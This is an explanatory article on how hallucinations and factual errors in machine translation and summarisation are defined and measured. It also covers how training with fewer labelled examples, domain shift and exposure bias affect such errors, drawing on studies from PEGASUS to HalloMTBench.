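# Factuality of machine translations and summaries from models trained on reduced labelled data, and how it is measured

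## Translation, summarisation and the ways of training with fewer labels

Machine translation turns a text in one language into a text with the same meaning in another. Automatic summarisation turns a long text into a short one that keeps the main points. In both tasks, a language model (a neural network that produces text) writes an output that should be based on a source text. The output can read well and still contain things the source does not support. For example, a translated leaflet may give the wrong dose, or a summary may place an event on a day the article does not mention. Such an output is unfaithful to its source, but it is not necessarily false.

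Developers train models to translate and summarise mainly on labelled examples, each of which pairs a source text with a human-written translation or summary, called the reference. Translation researchers call a collection of such pairs parallel text. Good references cost money, and most of the world's 7,000 or so languages have very little parallel text, so many papers study how to train models with fewer labels. It is reasonable to worry that a model with fewer examples to learn from will make more things up, but other things usually change along with the number of labels.

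### How a model writes from a source

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fan, Bhosale and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond English-Centric Multilingual Machine Translation*, describe the design they used for M2M-100, a translation model for 100 languages. An encoder turns the source tokens into a list of vectors $H$, one for each token. A decoder then writes the output one token at a time:

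$$v_{i+1} = \mathrm{decoder}(H, \ell, v_1, \ldots, v_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the target language and $v_1$ to $v_i$ are the tokens already in the output. Many newer systems have only a decoder, which continues a text that begins with the source. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built translation systems of both kinds from Llama 3, an open model from Meta.

In either design, each new token depends on both the source and the output so far, but the source may not have the stronger influence. A decoder that relies mostly on its earlier output can produce fluent text unrelated to the source.

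### What training rewards

Training adjusts the model so that the references become more probable. For a source $S$ and a reference with tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, minimise this quantity (they first put the source inside a short instruction):

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(t_k \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1}, S)$$

This is the log loss, and minimising it is likelihood training. If the model gives the next reference token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.7 to the loss. A probability of 1 in 100 adds 4.6, and 1 in 10,000 adds 9.2. A probability of zero makes the loss infinite. The reference tokens that the model gave the lowest probability therefore add the most to the loss, whether or not the source supports them.

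*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) gives an example from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs the opening of a news article with its headline. The source sentence is about Microsoft unveiling a new operating system, and the headline adds that businesses can get it "Thursday", a day that does not appear in the source. To do well on this pair, the model has to give "Thursday" a reasonably high probability, and Kang and Hashimoto point out that it must then also invent dates for other articles.

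In a hand-sorted sample of 300 Gigaword headlines, 35% needed facts absent from the source. Those headlines had an average log loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for headlines that followed from the source. This is only one noisy dataset, but the higher loss means that the unsupported headlines had more influence on training, on average, than the supported ones. Removing labelled examples could therefore make a model more faithful, if the ones removed have unsupported headlines.

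### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the PEGASUS experiment

A model now learns most of its language in pretraining, where it trains on huge amounts of ordinary text using a task that needs no human labels, such as filling in missing words. Labelled examples therefore no longer have to teach it the language. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of the task people want done, usually with the log loss above.

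In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) chose a pretraining task close to summarisation. They removed whole sentences from web pages and news articles, choosing those that shared many words with the rest of the document, and trained a model to write the missing sentences from the remaining text. The model, also named PEGASUS, has 568 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

They then tested how few labelled summaries the model needed. They fine-tuned it on the first 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples from each of 12 datasets, for up to 2,000 steps. They scored the results with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with the reference. The table gives some of their scores on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, on a scale to 100. The last column gives scores for a smaller model that had no pretraining and learned from the full training set.

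| Dataset | 0 examples | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Full set, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (BBC news) | 3.00 | 3.45 | 16.44 | 18.23 | 21.20 | 10.83 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 13.28 | 15.84 | 18.21 | 19.35 | 20.04 | 15.03 |
| Reddit TIFU (informal stories) | 3.06 | 2.91 | 4.09 | 6.85 | 8.18 | 1.94 |
| AESLC (email subject lines) | 3.86 | 4.91 | 7.20 | 15.45 | 20.85 | 7.39 |
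| BIGPATENT (patents) | 6.56 | 8.30 | 10.82 | 12.58 | 12.39 | 20.51 |

Zhang and colleagues tested a pretrained summarisation model on 12 datasets. On 8 of them, 100 labelled examples were enough for it to produce summaries of comparable quality to those of a fully trained model without pretraining. On 6, 1,000 examples were enough to beat the best earlier system. On XSum, the pretrained model did better with 100 examples than the model without pretraining did with more than 200,000. On patents, the fully trained model without pretraining did much better than the pretrained model with 100 examples.

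The oddest result in the table is the jump on XSum between 10 and 100 examples. The extra 90 articles probably taught the model the form of an XSum summary (a single sentence in BBC style) rather than much about the news, and pretraining had probably supplied nearly everything else. The counts also leave out the labelled validation examples that Zhang and colleagues used to choose the best version of the model from each run.

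Crowd workers also rated the summaries for overall quality from 1 to 5. On XSum, the model trained on 100 labelled examples averaged 3.2, the same as the human-written summaries. On Reddit TIFU, it averaged 2.1, while the human-written summaries averaged 3.3.

Neither ROUGE nor these ratings measure faithfulness, as one of the XSum samples printed with the results shows. In the article, thieves take "the animal" from a pet shop in Pengam. The reference summary mentions an African Grey parrot and Caerphilly, while the PEGASUS summary mentions a Yorkshire terrier and places the shop in Stoke-on-Trent. The parrot isn't in the article either, so fine-tuning on pairs like this one rewards a model for naming an animal that the article doesn't identify. The terrier summary scored 48 on ROUGE-1, which compares single words, while a vague but supported summary of a kidnapping case scored 34.

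M2M-100, at the other extreme, was trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs, few of which someone paid a translator to produce. Fan and colleagues used software to search the web for sentences that looked like translations of each other, and added back-translation, in which a model translates real text in the target language back into the source language to make a new pair. Comparing 100 summaries with 7.5 billion sentence pairs is a bit misleading, because the model trained on the summaries had already been pretrained, while M2M-100 had to learn its languages as well as the task from the pairs.

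Current practice mixes the two. In *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Gemma 3, an open Google model, with text from a pool of about 4.9 billion sentence pairs, then fine-tuned it on roughly 264,000 pairs.

### Four ways to end up with fewer labels

"Reduced labelled data" can mean that few labelled examples exist, that people label only a chosen few, that someone filters out part of a larger set, or that machine-made examples replace human-made ones.

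Scarcity is the familiar case. Alastruey and colleagues sort languages by how many parallel documents (mostly single sentences) they have:

- high-resource: more than 50 million
- mid-resource: 1 million to 50 million
- low-resource: 40,000 to 1 million
- extremely low-resource: 1,000 to 40,000
- zero-resource: fewer than 1,000

Alastruey and colleagues chose the boundaries partly by looking at translation quality, which shifts clearly at about 1 million documents and again at about 40,000. The lower figure is roughly a Bible plus one other source. Some languages with fewer than 1,000 documents are still translated well, and the researchers suspect that these closely resemble a language with plenty of data. Summarisation has even less data to work with. Many of the languages in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (Palen-Michel and Lignos, 2025) have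 fewer than 1,000 examples each.

When there are more source texts than the budget allows people to label, developers can use active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the texts to label. Giouroukis, Gidiotis and Tsoumakas (2025), in *DUAL*, simulated this for summarisation with a budget of 150 labelled examples. They argue that each example matters more as the set shrinks, because a few bad ones make up a larger share of it.

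Filtering starts from existing labels and discards some of them. Kang and Hashimoto's own remedy for the "Thursday" problem is to train on all the examples for a while, then drop those with the highest log loss. A developer who filters can end up with the same number of examples as one who had few labels to begin with, but with luck the filtering has removed mainly bad examples.

Machine-made examples make labelled data even harder to count. For their large fine-tuning set, Shang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 write several translations of each source sentence, kept the best according to automatic quality scores, and discarded examples that scored too low. Distillation also uses machine-made examples, since a smaller model trains on the outputs of a larger one. In summarisation, *Paired by the Teacher* (2025) cites work by Sahu and colleagues in which a small model matched the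 ROUGE scores of full supervision with 5% of the human-written pairs, after a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had supplied artificial documents and summaries.

### Prompting with no examples

The extreme case is zero-shot prompting, which means instructing a large language model to translate or summarise without fine-tuning it for the task. The name is slightly misleading, because the pretraining text may well contain translations and summaries.

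In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translated sentence pairs in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Only 0.34% of the training passages contained such a pair, but these passages held more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages. The researchers then trained small versions of PaLM without those passages. When translating into English from languages with plenty of data, a model with 1 billion parameters lost an average of 7.4 points on BLEU, which scores the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. A model with 8 billion parameters lost about 2 to 3 points. They did not test this at full size, so it is unknown how much the largest models depend on such pairs.

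In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch on mostly English text, adding parallel text in different ways. Without parallel text, the model scored 2.5 BLEU from English into Indonesian, so it could barely translate. With sentence pairs spread through the training text, it scored 22. When they used the same sentences but separated each one from its translation, the score was only 2.0, so the extra Indonesian text alone does not explain the gain. The score reached 44 when they saved the pairs for the end of training and used only one language pair and direction. They could run each setting only once, but gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

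There is less evidence for summaries. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web text, could write a summary when "TL;DR" was added after an article, presumably because people on the web introduce summaries that way. Zhang and colleagues found that 15% to 20% of XSum's test summaries overlapped heavily with the web text they used for pretraining, although removing those examples changed the ROUGE scores by no more than 1%.

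Fine-tuning sometimes does better than prompting. Palen-Michel and Lignos compared prompted models with mT5, an older and smaller multilingual model, which they fine-tuned on summaries from many languages at once. The fine-tuned mT5 did better on most measures. In Khmer it scored 38 on ROUGE-1, while the best of the smaller prompted models scored 16. The prompted models were all open and well behind the best of 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

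### Number, quality or use

The quality of labels and the way developers use them may matter more than their number. The most striking evidence for this comes from Zhu and colleagues, who fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, on only 32 sentence pairs. Across 11 translation directions, it did as well as or better than three general-purpose chat models. Increasing the training set from 32 pairs to 1,024 added about 2 points on COMET, an automatic quality score out of 100, and increasing it to 75,000 added another half a point. Shang and colleagues, who used newer models and 46 languages, found that returns began to diminish much later, at around 100,000 pairs for their largest models.

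*Quality or Quantity?* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for low-resource languages, where the amount of parallel text mattered most. The two findings are probably compatible, since labelled data may matter most for languages that the model saw least in pretraining. Zhu and colleagues' 11 directions all involve languages that were in Llama 2's pretraining text, so the 32 pairs only had to demonstrate the task. When they tried Icelandic and Hausa, which were nearly absent from that text, 1,024 pairs brought modest gains. The model produced words in the right language, but its translations often strayed far from the meaning of the source.

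Most of these figures are general quality scores. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, counted severe failures directly. They planted small errors, such as misspellings, in the source and looked for translations that collapsed because of them. They compared the largest M2M-100 model with SMaLL100, a much smaller model distilled from it on 456 million of the 7.5 billion pairs. In low-resource languages, SMaLL100 collapsed on 0.21% of sentences and M2M-100 on 0.30%. Both rates are very low, and the difference is small. Guerreiro and colleagues attribute it to SMaLL100's shallower decoder and its equal share of training pairs for every translation direction, not to its smaller training set.

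## What counts as a hallucination or factual error

Collapsed translations like these are rare and fairly easy to recognise. Most errors are smaller, and researchers disagree about which of them to count, partly because a statement in a summary or translation can be judged in two ways. It is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true, whether or not the source contains it.

Take this invented news item:

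> The Eiffel Tower reopened on Tuesday after a two-day strike. The tower, which first opened in 1899, draws about six million visitors a year.

Suppose everything in it is true except the year, which is a misprint for 1889. Four summaries then give all four combinations.

| Summary | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower has reopened after a two-day strike. | Yes | Yes |
| The Eiffel Tower, which first opened in 1899, has reopened. | Yes | No |
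| The Eiffel Tower in Paris has reopened after a strike. | No | Yes |
| The strike kept six million visitors away from the Eiffel Tower. | No | No |

Researchers call the addition of "Paris" a factual hallucination because it is true but missing from the source, and few readers would mind it. The summary with 1899 misleads the reader, but the error comes from the source. A summary that gave the correct year, 1889, would contradict the source, so a check against the source alone would flag the correction as an error and miss the wrong date.

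### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, divided unfaithful content into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error contradicts or misuses information in the source, such as presenting the yearly visitor figure as the number of people a strike kept away. An extrinsic error adds information that the source lacks, such as a pay rise for the strikers. Adding "Paris" is also extrinsic by this definition, though calling it an error is harsh.

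Their examples are summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked to run for mayor of London. One model wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival but does not describe him as a former mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another model wrote "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", in which "Nigel" is extrinsic. The "2016" in the human-written summary is also extrinsic because it appears nowhere in the article, even though it is the correct year of the election.

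To measure how common such errors were, Maynez and colleagues randomly selected 500 articles from the XSum test set and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from models and one from the BBC. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked the unsupported words. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three had marked at least one word in it. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the unfaithful model summaries were true, and again all three had to agree. The figures are percentages of summaries.

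| Written by | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | Either | Faithful | Faithful or factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN (can copy words from the source) | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| TCONVS2S (uses the article's topics) | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| TRANS2S (no pretraining) | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| BERTS2S (same design, pretrained) | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
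| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 | not assessed |

More than three quarters of the human-written references in XSum were unfaithful because of how the dataset was built. Each reference is the sentence that introduces the article, and only the text after it counts as the source. If the journalist gave a name or date in that sentence and didn't repeat it, nothing in the source supports it.

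BERTS2S scored higher than the BBC journalists on faithfulness alone, 26.9% to 23.1%, but that doesn't show that its summaries were more reliable. The intrinsic column separates the models from the journalists much better, because the models misused the article's own information more than twice as often. All four models are long obsolete, so the table is now useful mainly as evidence about the references and the definitions.

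### Whether true additions are errors

Maynez and colleagues considered additions acceptable if they were true and improved the summary, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. Only 7.8% of the BERTS2S summaries were unfaithful but true, and they reported that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a much higher share of true hallucinations on the same dataset. They labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by BART, another pretrained model. The source lacked 862 of these, and 441 of the 862, about half, were true. Maynez and colleagues had found less than a tenth. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies counted. Cao and colleagues judged each name or number separately, so a true addition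 counted even when the rest of the summary was wrong, while the earlier annotators had to agree unanimously that a whole summary was true. BART was also the better model, which may explain some of the gap.

One of the BART summaries shows why people defend true additions. The article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The added words help a reader who has forgotten who he is, and a human editor might well have added them too.

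But a model that correctly adds "Jean-Claude" to Juncker's name is doing much the same thing as one that wrongly adds "Nigel" to Goldsmith's, and someone who sees only the summary can't tell which name is right. True additions can also go out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, so a model that learned his title before then would be wrong to add it to a summary of a newer article. People who summarise contracts or medical notes may want only what is in the document.

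Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, put true additions in a category of their own. Let $D$ be the source document, $E$ knowledge of the world, $s$ a sentence of the summary, and $\vDash$ "logically implies". Their main categories are then:

- supported: $D \vDash s$
- contradicting: $D \vDash \neg s$
- out-dependent: $D \nvDash s$, but $E \cup D \vDash s$
- fabricated: $D \nvDash s$, $D \nvDash \neg s$ and $E \cup D \nvDash s$

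Knowledge of the language itself doesn't count as part of $E$, but the line between knowing a language and knowing the world is blurry. In one of their examples, the article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986, and the summary credits him with winning the Masters Tournament six times. To a golf fan that is a paraphrase. Everyone else has to look it up, so Ding and colleagues class it as out-dependent. (They also assume that the source and the world never conflict, which leaves no place for the misprinted 1899.)

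Two graduate students sorted 2,044 sentences this way, from 412 summaries written by models that included GPT-5. They found 74% faithful, about 15% contradicting or fabricated, and 9% out-dependent. The choice of definition matters more for GPT-5 than for most of the models. Only 6% of its sentences were contradicting or fabricated, but another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous, so its error rate is between 6% and 22%, depending on how many of those count as errors. The prompt told the models to use only the passage, which gives some support to the stricter count, since even a true addition broke that instruction.

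A separate category seems the best answer, since it lets people who use the results decide for themselves.

### Types of translation error

Translators have less freedom to add information than people who write summaries. Translation researchers assess how far the output departs from the source, and rarely ask whether an addition is true.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination that occur with ordinary input. A detached hallucination is fluent but has little or nothing to do with the source. For example, one of the paper's models turned a German sentence about the need for rigorous checks into a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination wrongly repeats words or phrases. In one case, a sentence about a factory reaching 30 million pizzas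 became a rambling passage about the United States that contained "has been in" three times.

They also used a test for hallucination under perturbation, meaning a translation that falls apart after a tiny change to the source. It works like this:

1. Translate the source, and continue only if the result scores above 0.09 against the reference on an adjusted version of BLEU that runs from 0 to 1.
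2. Put one common word at the start of the source and translate again.
3. Count a hallucination if the new translation scores below 0.01 against the old one, which means that they share almost nothing.

This test measures how fragile the model is. A model can fail it on a sentence that it normally translates well, so the result cannot be compared with a count of bad translations in ordinary use.

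Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, divided detached hallucinations by severity. Fully detached hallucinations keep nothing of the source, while strongly detached ones keep some of it. In one strongly detached example, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. They did not count omissions, where the translation leaves out part of the source, or mistranslations, where it renders part of the source incorrectly, as hallucinations.

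Telling a mistranslation from a hallucination can be difficult. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) uses a test, written by professional linguists, that annotators can apply word by word. A wrong word is hallucinated only if it does not belong to the same general category of meaning as the source word, has no other connection in meaning to it, and the annotator cannot think of a reasonable explanation of how one led to the other. *HalOmi* then grades hallucinations by length. One or two hallucinated words are a word-level hallucination, three or more are a partial one, and nearly the whole sentence is a full one. It grades omissions the same way.

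The German sentence "Nehmen Sie nicht mehr als zwei Tabletten pro Tag" means "Do not take more than two tablets a day". Annotators would probably sort the following bad translations of it as shown, using either the 2022 scheme based on detachment or the 2023 word-by-word scheme.

| English output | Detachment scheme | Word-by-word scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Do not take more than ten tablets a day. | Other error | Mistranslation |
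| Take more than two tablets a day. | Other error | Word-level omission |
| Do not take more than two tablets. | Omission | Word-level omission |
| Do not take more than two tablets a day, and avoid alcohol. | Other error | Partial hallucination |
| Do not take more than more than more than two tablets a day. | Oscillatory hallucination | Unclear, since the repeated words match the source |
| The tablets come in two colours. | Strongly detached hallucination | Partial hallucination |
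| Breakfast is served on the terrace. | Fully detached hallucination | Full hallucination |

The two schemes differ most clearly on the added advice about alcohol. Some researchers label small additions separately. *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (2024) classifies a stray Spanish "todos" ("all") as an "addition" and uses "hallucination" only for text that is unrelated, repetitive or gibberish.

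### Small errors that do serious harm

Neither scheme counts the first two outputs in the table as hallucinations, although they are the most dangerous. A patient who reads "ten tablets" doesn't know that something has gone wrong, unlike one who asks about tablets and reads about breakfast.

Guerreiro and colleagues call mistranslated names and dates "rather critical" for systems in real use, but don't count them as hallucinations because the output is still an attempted translation of the source. This is a sensible choice for research on causes. In their data, the methods that detected hallucinations differed from those that detected other errors, which suggests that the two groups really are different. But excluding mistranslated names and dates makes the hallucination rate a poor measure of safety.

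*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested machine translation at Seattle Children's Hospital. The hospital's staff chose a conventional translation system over a large language model, partly because they worried about hallucinations. Professional translators graded 148 passages from 34 real sets of instructions, without knowing whether a person or the system had translated them. The study's examples of the worst grade, "harms patient", are a translation that left out the instruction to take rescue medicine and one that changed a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, into a "test tube".

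In Spanish, 7% of passages had errors that could affect care, both for the system and for the professional translators. In Vietnamese the figures were 41% for the system and 14% for the professionals, in Chinese 52% and 20%, and in Somali 92% and 13%. Only one translator graded each passage, but that can't explain a gap as large as the Somali one. The instructions date from 2023 and 2024, and newer systems may do better. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found no potentially harmful errors from ChatGPT-4 in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese or Vietnamese, but they tested only four short sets of instructions. Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate did make such errors, some of them in abbreviations.

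Another approach defines errors by their consequences. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) tests models on "critical errors", which include wrong numbers, dates or units, flipped negations, wrong names, and lost or invented safety warnings. Both tablet errors count under this definition, but its weakness is that the consequences depend on what the translation is for. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a Danish translation of a maths problem in which "2 miles" became "3 km". That conversion would suit a traveller, but it changes the numbers a pupil has to work with. In a French medical question from the same collection, a boy who had grown breasts became a female patient, which changes the likely diagnosis even though the French words for a male and a female patient differ by one letter.

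### HalloMTBench and large language models

Older translation models could do little except translate. A large language model receives an instruction as well as a source, and it can fail to follow either. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, therefore widened the definition for HalloMTBench, a collection of hallucinated translations published in October 2025. They separate instruction detachment, where the model doesn't do the task, from source detachment, where it does the task but departs from the text. Each has two categories:

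- Untranslated content (instruction detachment): asked for Chinese, a model paraphrased an English message in English.
- Incorrect language (instruction detachment): asked for Japanese, a model wrote Chinese.
- Extraneous addition (source detachment): "I got a Sky Q Mini Box" became a purchase on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.
- Repetition (source detachment): a model translated a sentence about a hotel, then wrote one Chinese character over and over.

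In some early work, copying the source counted as a hallucination. Raunak and colleagues deliberately excluded it, and the untranslated category includes it again. The definition still excludes minor additions, omissions, wrong numbers and lost negations.

To build the collection, Wu and colleagues had four models translate 4.07 million English sentences: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The roughly 16 million translations were into 11 languages, all with plenty of training text. Three other language models then checked the translations for hallucinations. Five professional linguists reviewed those flagged by at least two of the three models and confirmed 5,435 cases.

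The measured rate is roughly 1 in 3,000. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, even under this definition, because no linguist saw the cases that the three models missed. Wu and colleagues report that the models agreed with the linguists at least 94% of the time, but they measured this only on confirmed cases, so the figure doesn't show how many the models missed. The rate was highest for very short sources, at about 0.24% for those under 50 characters. The number of confirmed cases also varied by language, with 1,025 in Portuguese and 51 in Chinese.

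Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate the sources of the confirmed cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 33% for GPT-4o-mini to 84% for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small open translation model from ByteDance. These rates overstate how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use, because the test included only sources on which at least one model had already failed. The ranking also calls for some caution, since all three models used as judges were among the 17 being judged.

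### How the definition changes the count

The mix of errors in HalloMTBench differs a lot between models. Of GPT-4o-mini's confirmed hallucinations, 69% were in the wrong language, while 69% of Qwen3-Max's were extraneous additions. The 2022 detachment scheme has no category for output in the wrong language, so most of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations might not be counted under it.

In three of the datasets, the same outputs can be counted in several ways. The 3,415 translations come from Guerreiro and colleagues, who chose many of them because automatic methods had flagged them as suspicious, so the shares of errors are far higher than in normal use.

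| Outputs | What counts as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,415 translations from German into English | Fully detached hallucinations only | 3.5% |
| The same translations | All detached and oscillatory hallucinations | 8.6% |
| The same translations | Any translation error | 40.0% |
| 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in BART summaries | False, unverifiable or misused | 16.8% |
| The same names, places, dates and numbers | Anything the source does not support | 32.3% |
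| 2,044 sentences from summaries, some by GPT-5 | Contradicting or fabricated | about 15% |
| The same sentences | Contradicting, fabricated or out-dependent | about 24% |

The definition of hallucination affects any comparison between models trained on more and less labelled data. Suppose that a smaller training set led to fewer translations detached from the source but more wrong numbers. A count of detached translations alone would show an improvement, even though a hospital would find the translations worse. In summarisation, a model that learned from fewer XSum references might add fewer facts, both true and false, that are missing from the source. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether true additions count as errors.

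Many papers don't give enough detail for a reader to work out which definition applies. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people checked outputs for hallucinations. Five gave no definition. Eleven didn't make clear what annotators had compared the output with, and only seven used knowledge from outside the source. Under one set of instructions, annotators had to mark a hallucination "even if there is one stuff that is not correct".

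Even the standard terms vary in meaning. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a broad survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source document, much as Maynez and colleagues did. But its example is a chatbot that says Charles Dickens wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, which most people would call a factual error.

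## Why translation models trained on little parallel text hallucinate

A translation model can learn which words tend to follow which from any text in the target language, but it can learn which target words correspond to which source words only from sentence pairs. A model trained on few pairs can therefore produce fluent text while still making weak use of the source. When it can't make much use of a source sentence, it continues its own output with whatever usually comes next.

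Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, describe a neural translation model as a language model of the target language that also receives a representation of the source. Its design does not force the output to cover the whole source. Earlier statistical systems built each translation from matching phrases and had to account for every source word, so their bad translations were usually clumsy but still related to the source.

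If this account is right, scarce parallel text should lead to more hallucinations. But most of the experiments behind it varied something that often comes with scarcity, such as a narrow range of subjects or badly matched pairs, rather than the amount of text.

### Unfamiliar subjects

Müller and colleagues trained a German–English system on 1.1 million sentence pairs of medical text, then tested it on more medical text and on four other domains: software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. The main author rated 100 translations from each domain without knowing which system had produced them. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but did not convey the meaning of the source.

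| Translated by | Hallucinations, medical text | Hallucinations, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Neural system | 2% | 35% |
| Statistical system | 1% | 4% |
| Human translators | 2% | 2% |

In one case, a model translated "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it") as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment". Its training data presumably contained many sentences like this output and very few about subtlety.

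Outside medicine, the neural and statistical systems had almost the same average BLEU score, 11.7 and 11.8 respectively. The neural system's errors were harder to spot because they read well, while most of the statistical system's output was obviously broken English.

The sentences could be translated. When the researchers trained a neural system on all five domains together, the average score on the four non-medical ones rose to 35.4. That system had both more training text and more varied text, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

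The medical system's problem was that all of its 1.1 million pairs were about medicine, not that it had too few. Low-resource languages often have the same problem because their parallel text comes from only a few domains. Müller and colleagues also trained a system for Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 speakers, on 100,000 pairs of mostly legal text and government press releases. It scored 52.5 BLEU on similar text and 18.9 on blog posts. They did not count hallucinations in Romansh, so it is only an inference that the blog translations contained many.

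### Exposure bias

During likelihood training, the model predicts each word of the reference from the correct words before it, but when it translates, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A model that has only continued correct text is not trained to recover from early mistakes, and it may learn to rely too heavily on the preceding words.

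Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. To find out whether it contributes to hallucination, Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, used the same medical training text and the same four unfamiliar domains. They first trained models in the ordinary way, then continued with minimum risk training, in which the model writes several translations $\tilde{y}$ of each source $S$ (four in this case). Training then reduces their expected error:

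$$\sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid S)\,\Delta(\tilde{y}, r)$$

Here $r$ is the reference and $\Delta$ is 1 minus a form of BLEU. The model now learns from its own translations, which are the kind of text it will have to continue when it translates.

Two annotators checked 500 out-of-domain translations from each system. Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations from 35% to 29% of translations in one model, and from 33% to 26% in a better model whose ordinary training included a technique against overconfidence. The training sentence pairs were the same before and after, so the training method must account for some of the hallucinations, although roughly four in five remained.

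Wang and Sennrich also looked at where a translation goes wrong. For each out-of-domain source sentence, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the words of the correct translation and to those of a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. The model clearly preferred the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, the random sentence was about as probable. So once an output has begun like a medical leaflet, the source does little to correct it. For example, the ordinary model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". After minimum risk training, it wrote "We have found it", which is nearly right.

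With medical sources, the model favored the correct opening words much more strongly, so few translations began with the wrong ones. This may explain why only 1% to 2% of its in-domain translations were hallucinations, even though it also relied too much on its own earlier words there.

It also helps to explain why hallucinations can increase when translation software considers more options, which should improve the result. The software usually keeps several partial translations and finally picks the most probable one. With the better model, the hallucination rate rose from 27% with one partial translation to 33% with four and 39% with 50. A larger set gives a wrong opening more chance to survive the first few words, after which continuing it lowers the translation's probability very little. Minimum risk training lowered the three rates to 24%, 26% and 32%.

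These figures agree closely with the earlier 35%, but they are not independent confirmation, since the two studies share their data and an author.

### Memorised and misaligned sentence pairs

Raunak and colleagues worked with a much smaller collection, 160,000 German–English pairs, which would count as low-resource on the scale that Alastruey and colleagues use. They wanted to know whether sentence pairs that a model has memorised are the ones on which it is most fragile. They defined the memorisation of a pair $i$ as

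$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \mathrm{E}[M_i \mid i \text{ in training}] - \mathrm{E}[M_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

where $M_i$ measures how closely the model's translation of the source matches the reference. A high value means that the model translates the sentence well only if it has already seen the answer. To estimate it, they trained ten models, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 pairs.

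They then put a common word in front of each source, the test for hallucination under perturbation described earlier. With chrF, which scores matching sequences of characters, 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences produced a hallucination, compared with 1 of 100 sentences chosen at random from the rest. With BLEU, the counts were 42 and 2, and with a measure that accepts only exact matches, 8 and 4. The memorised sentences produced more hallucinations with all three measures, but the size of the gap depended a lot on the measure.

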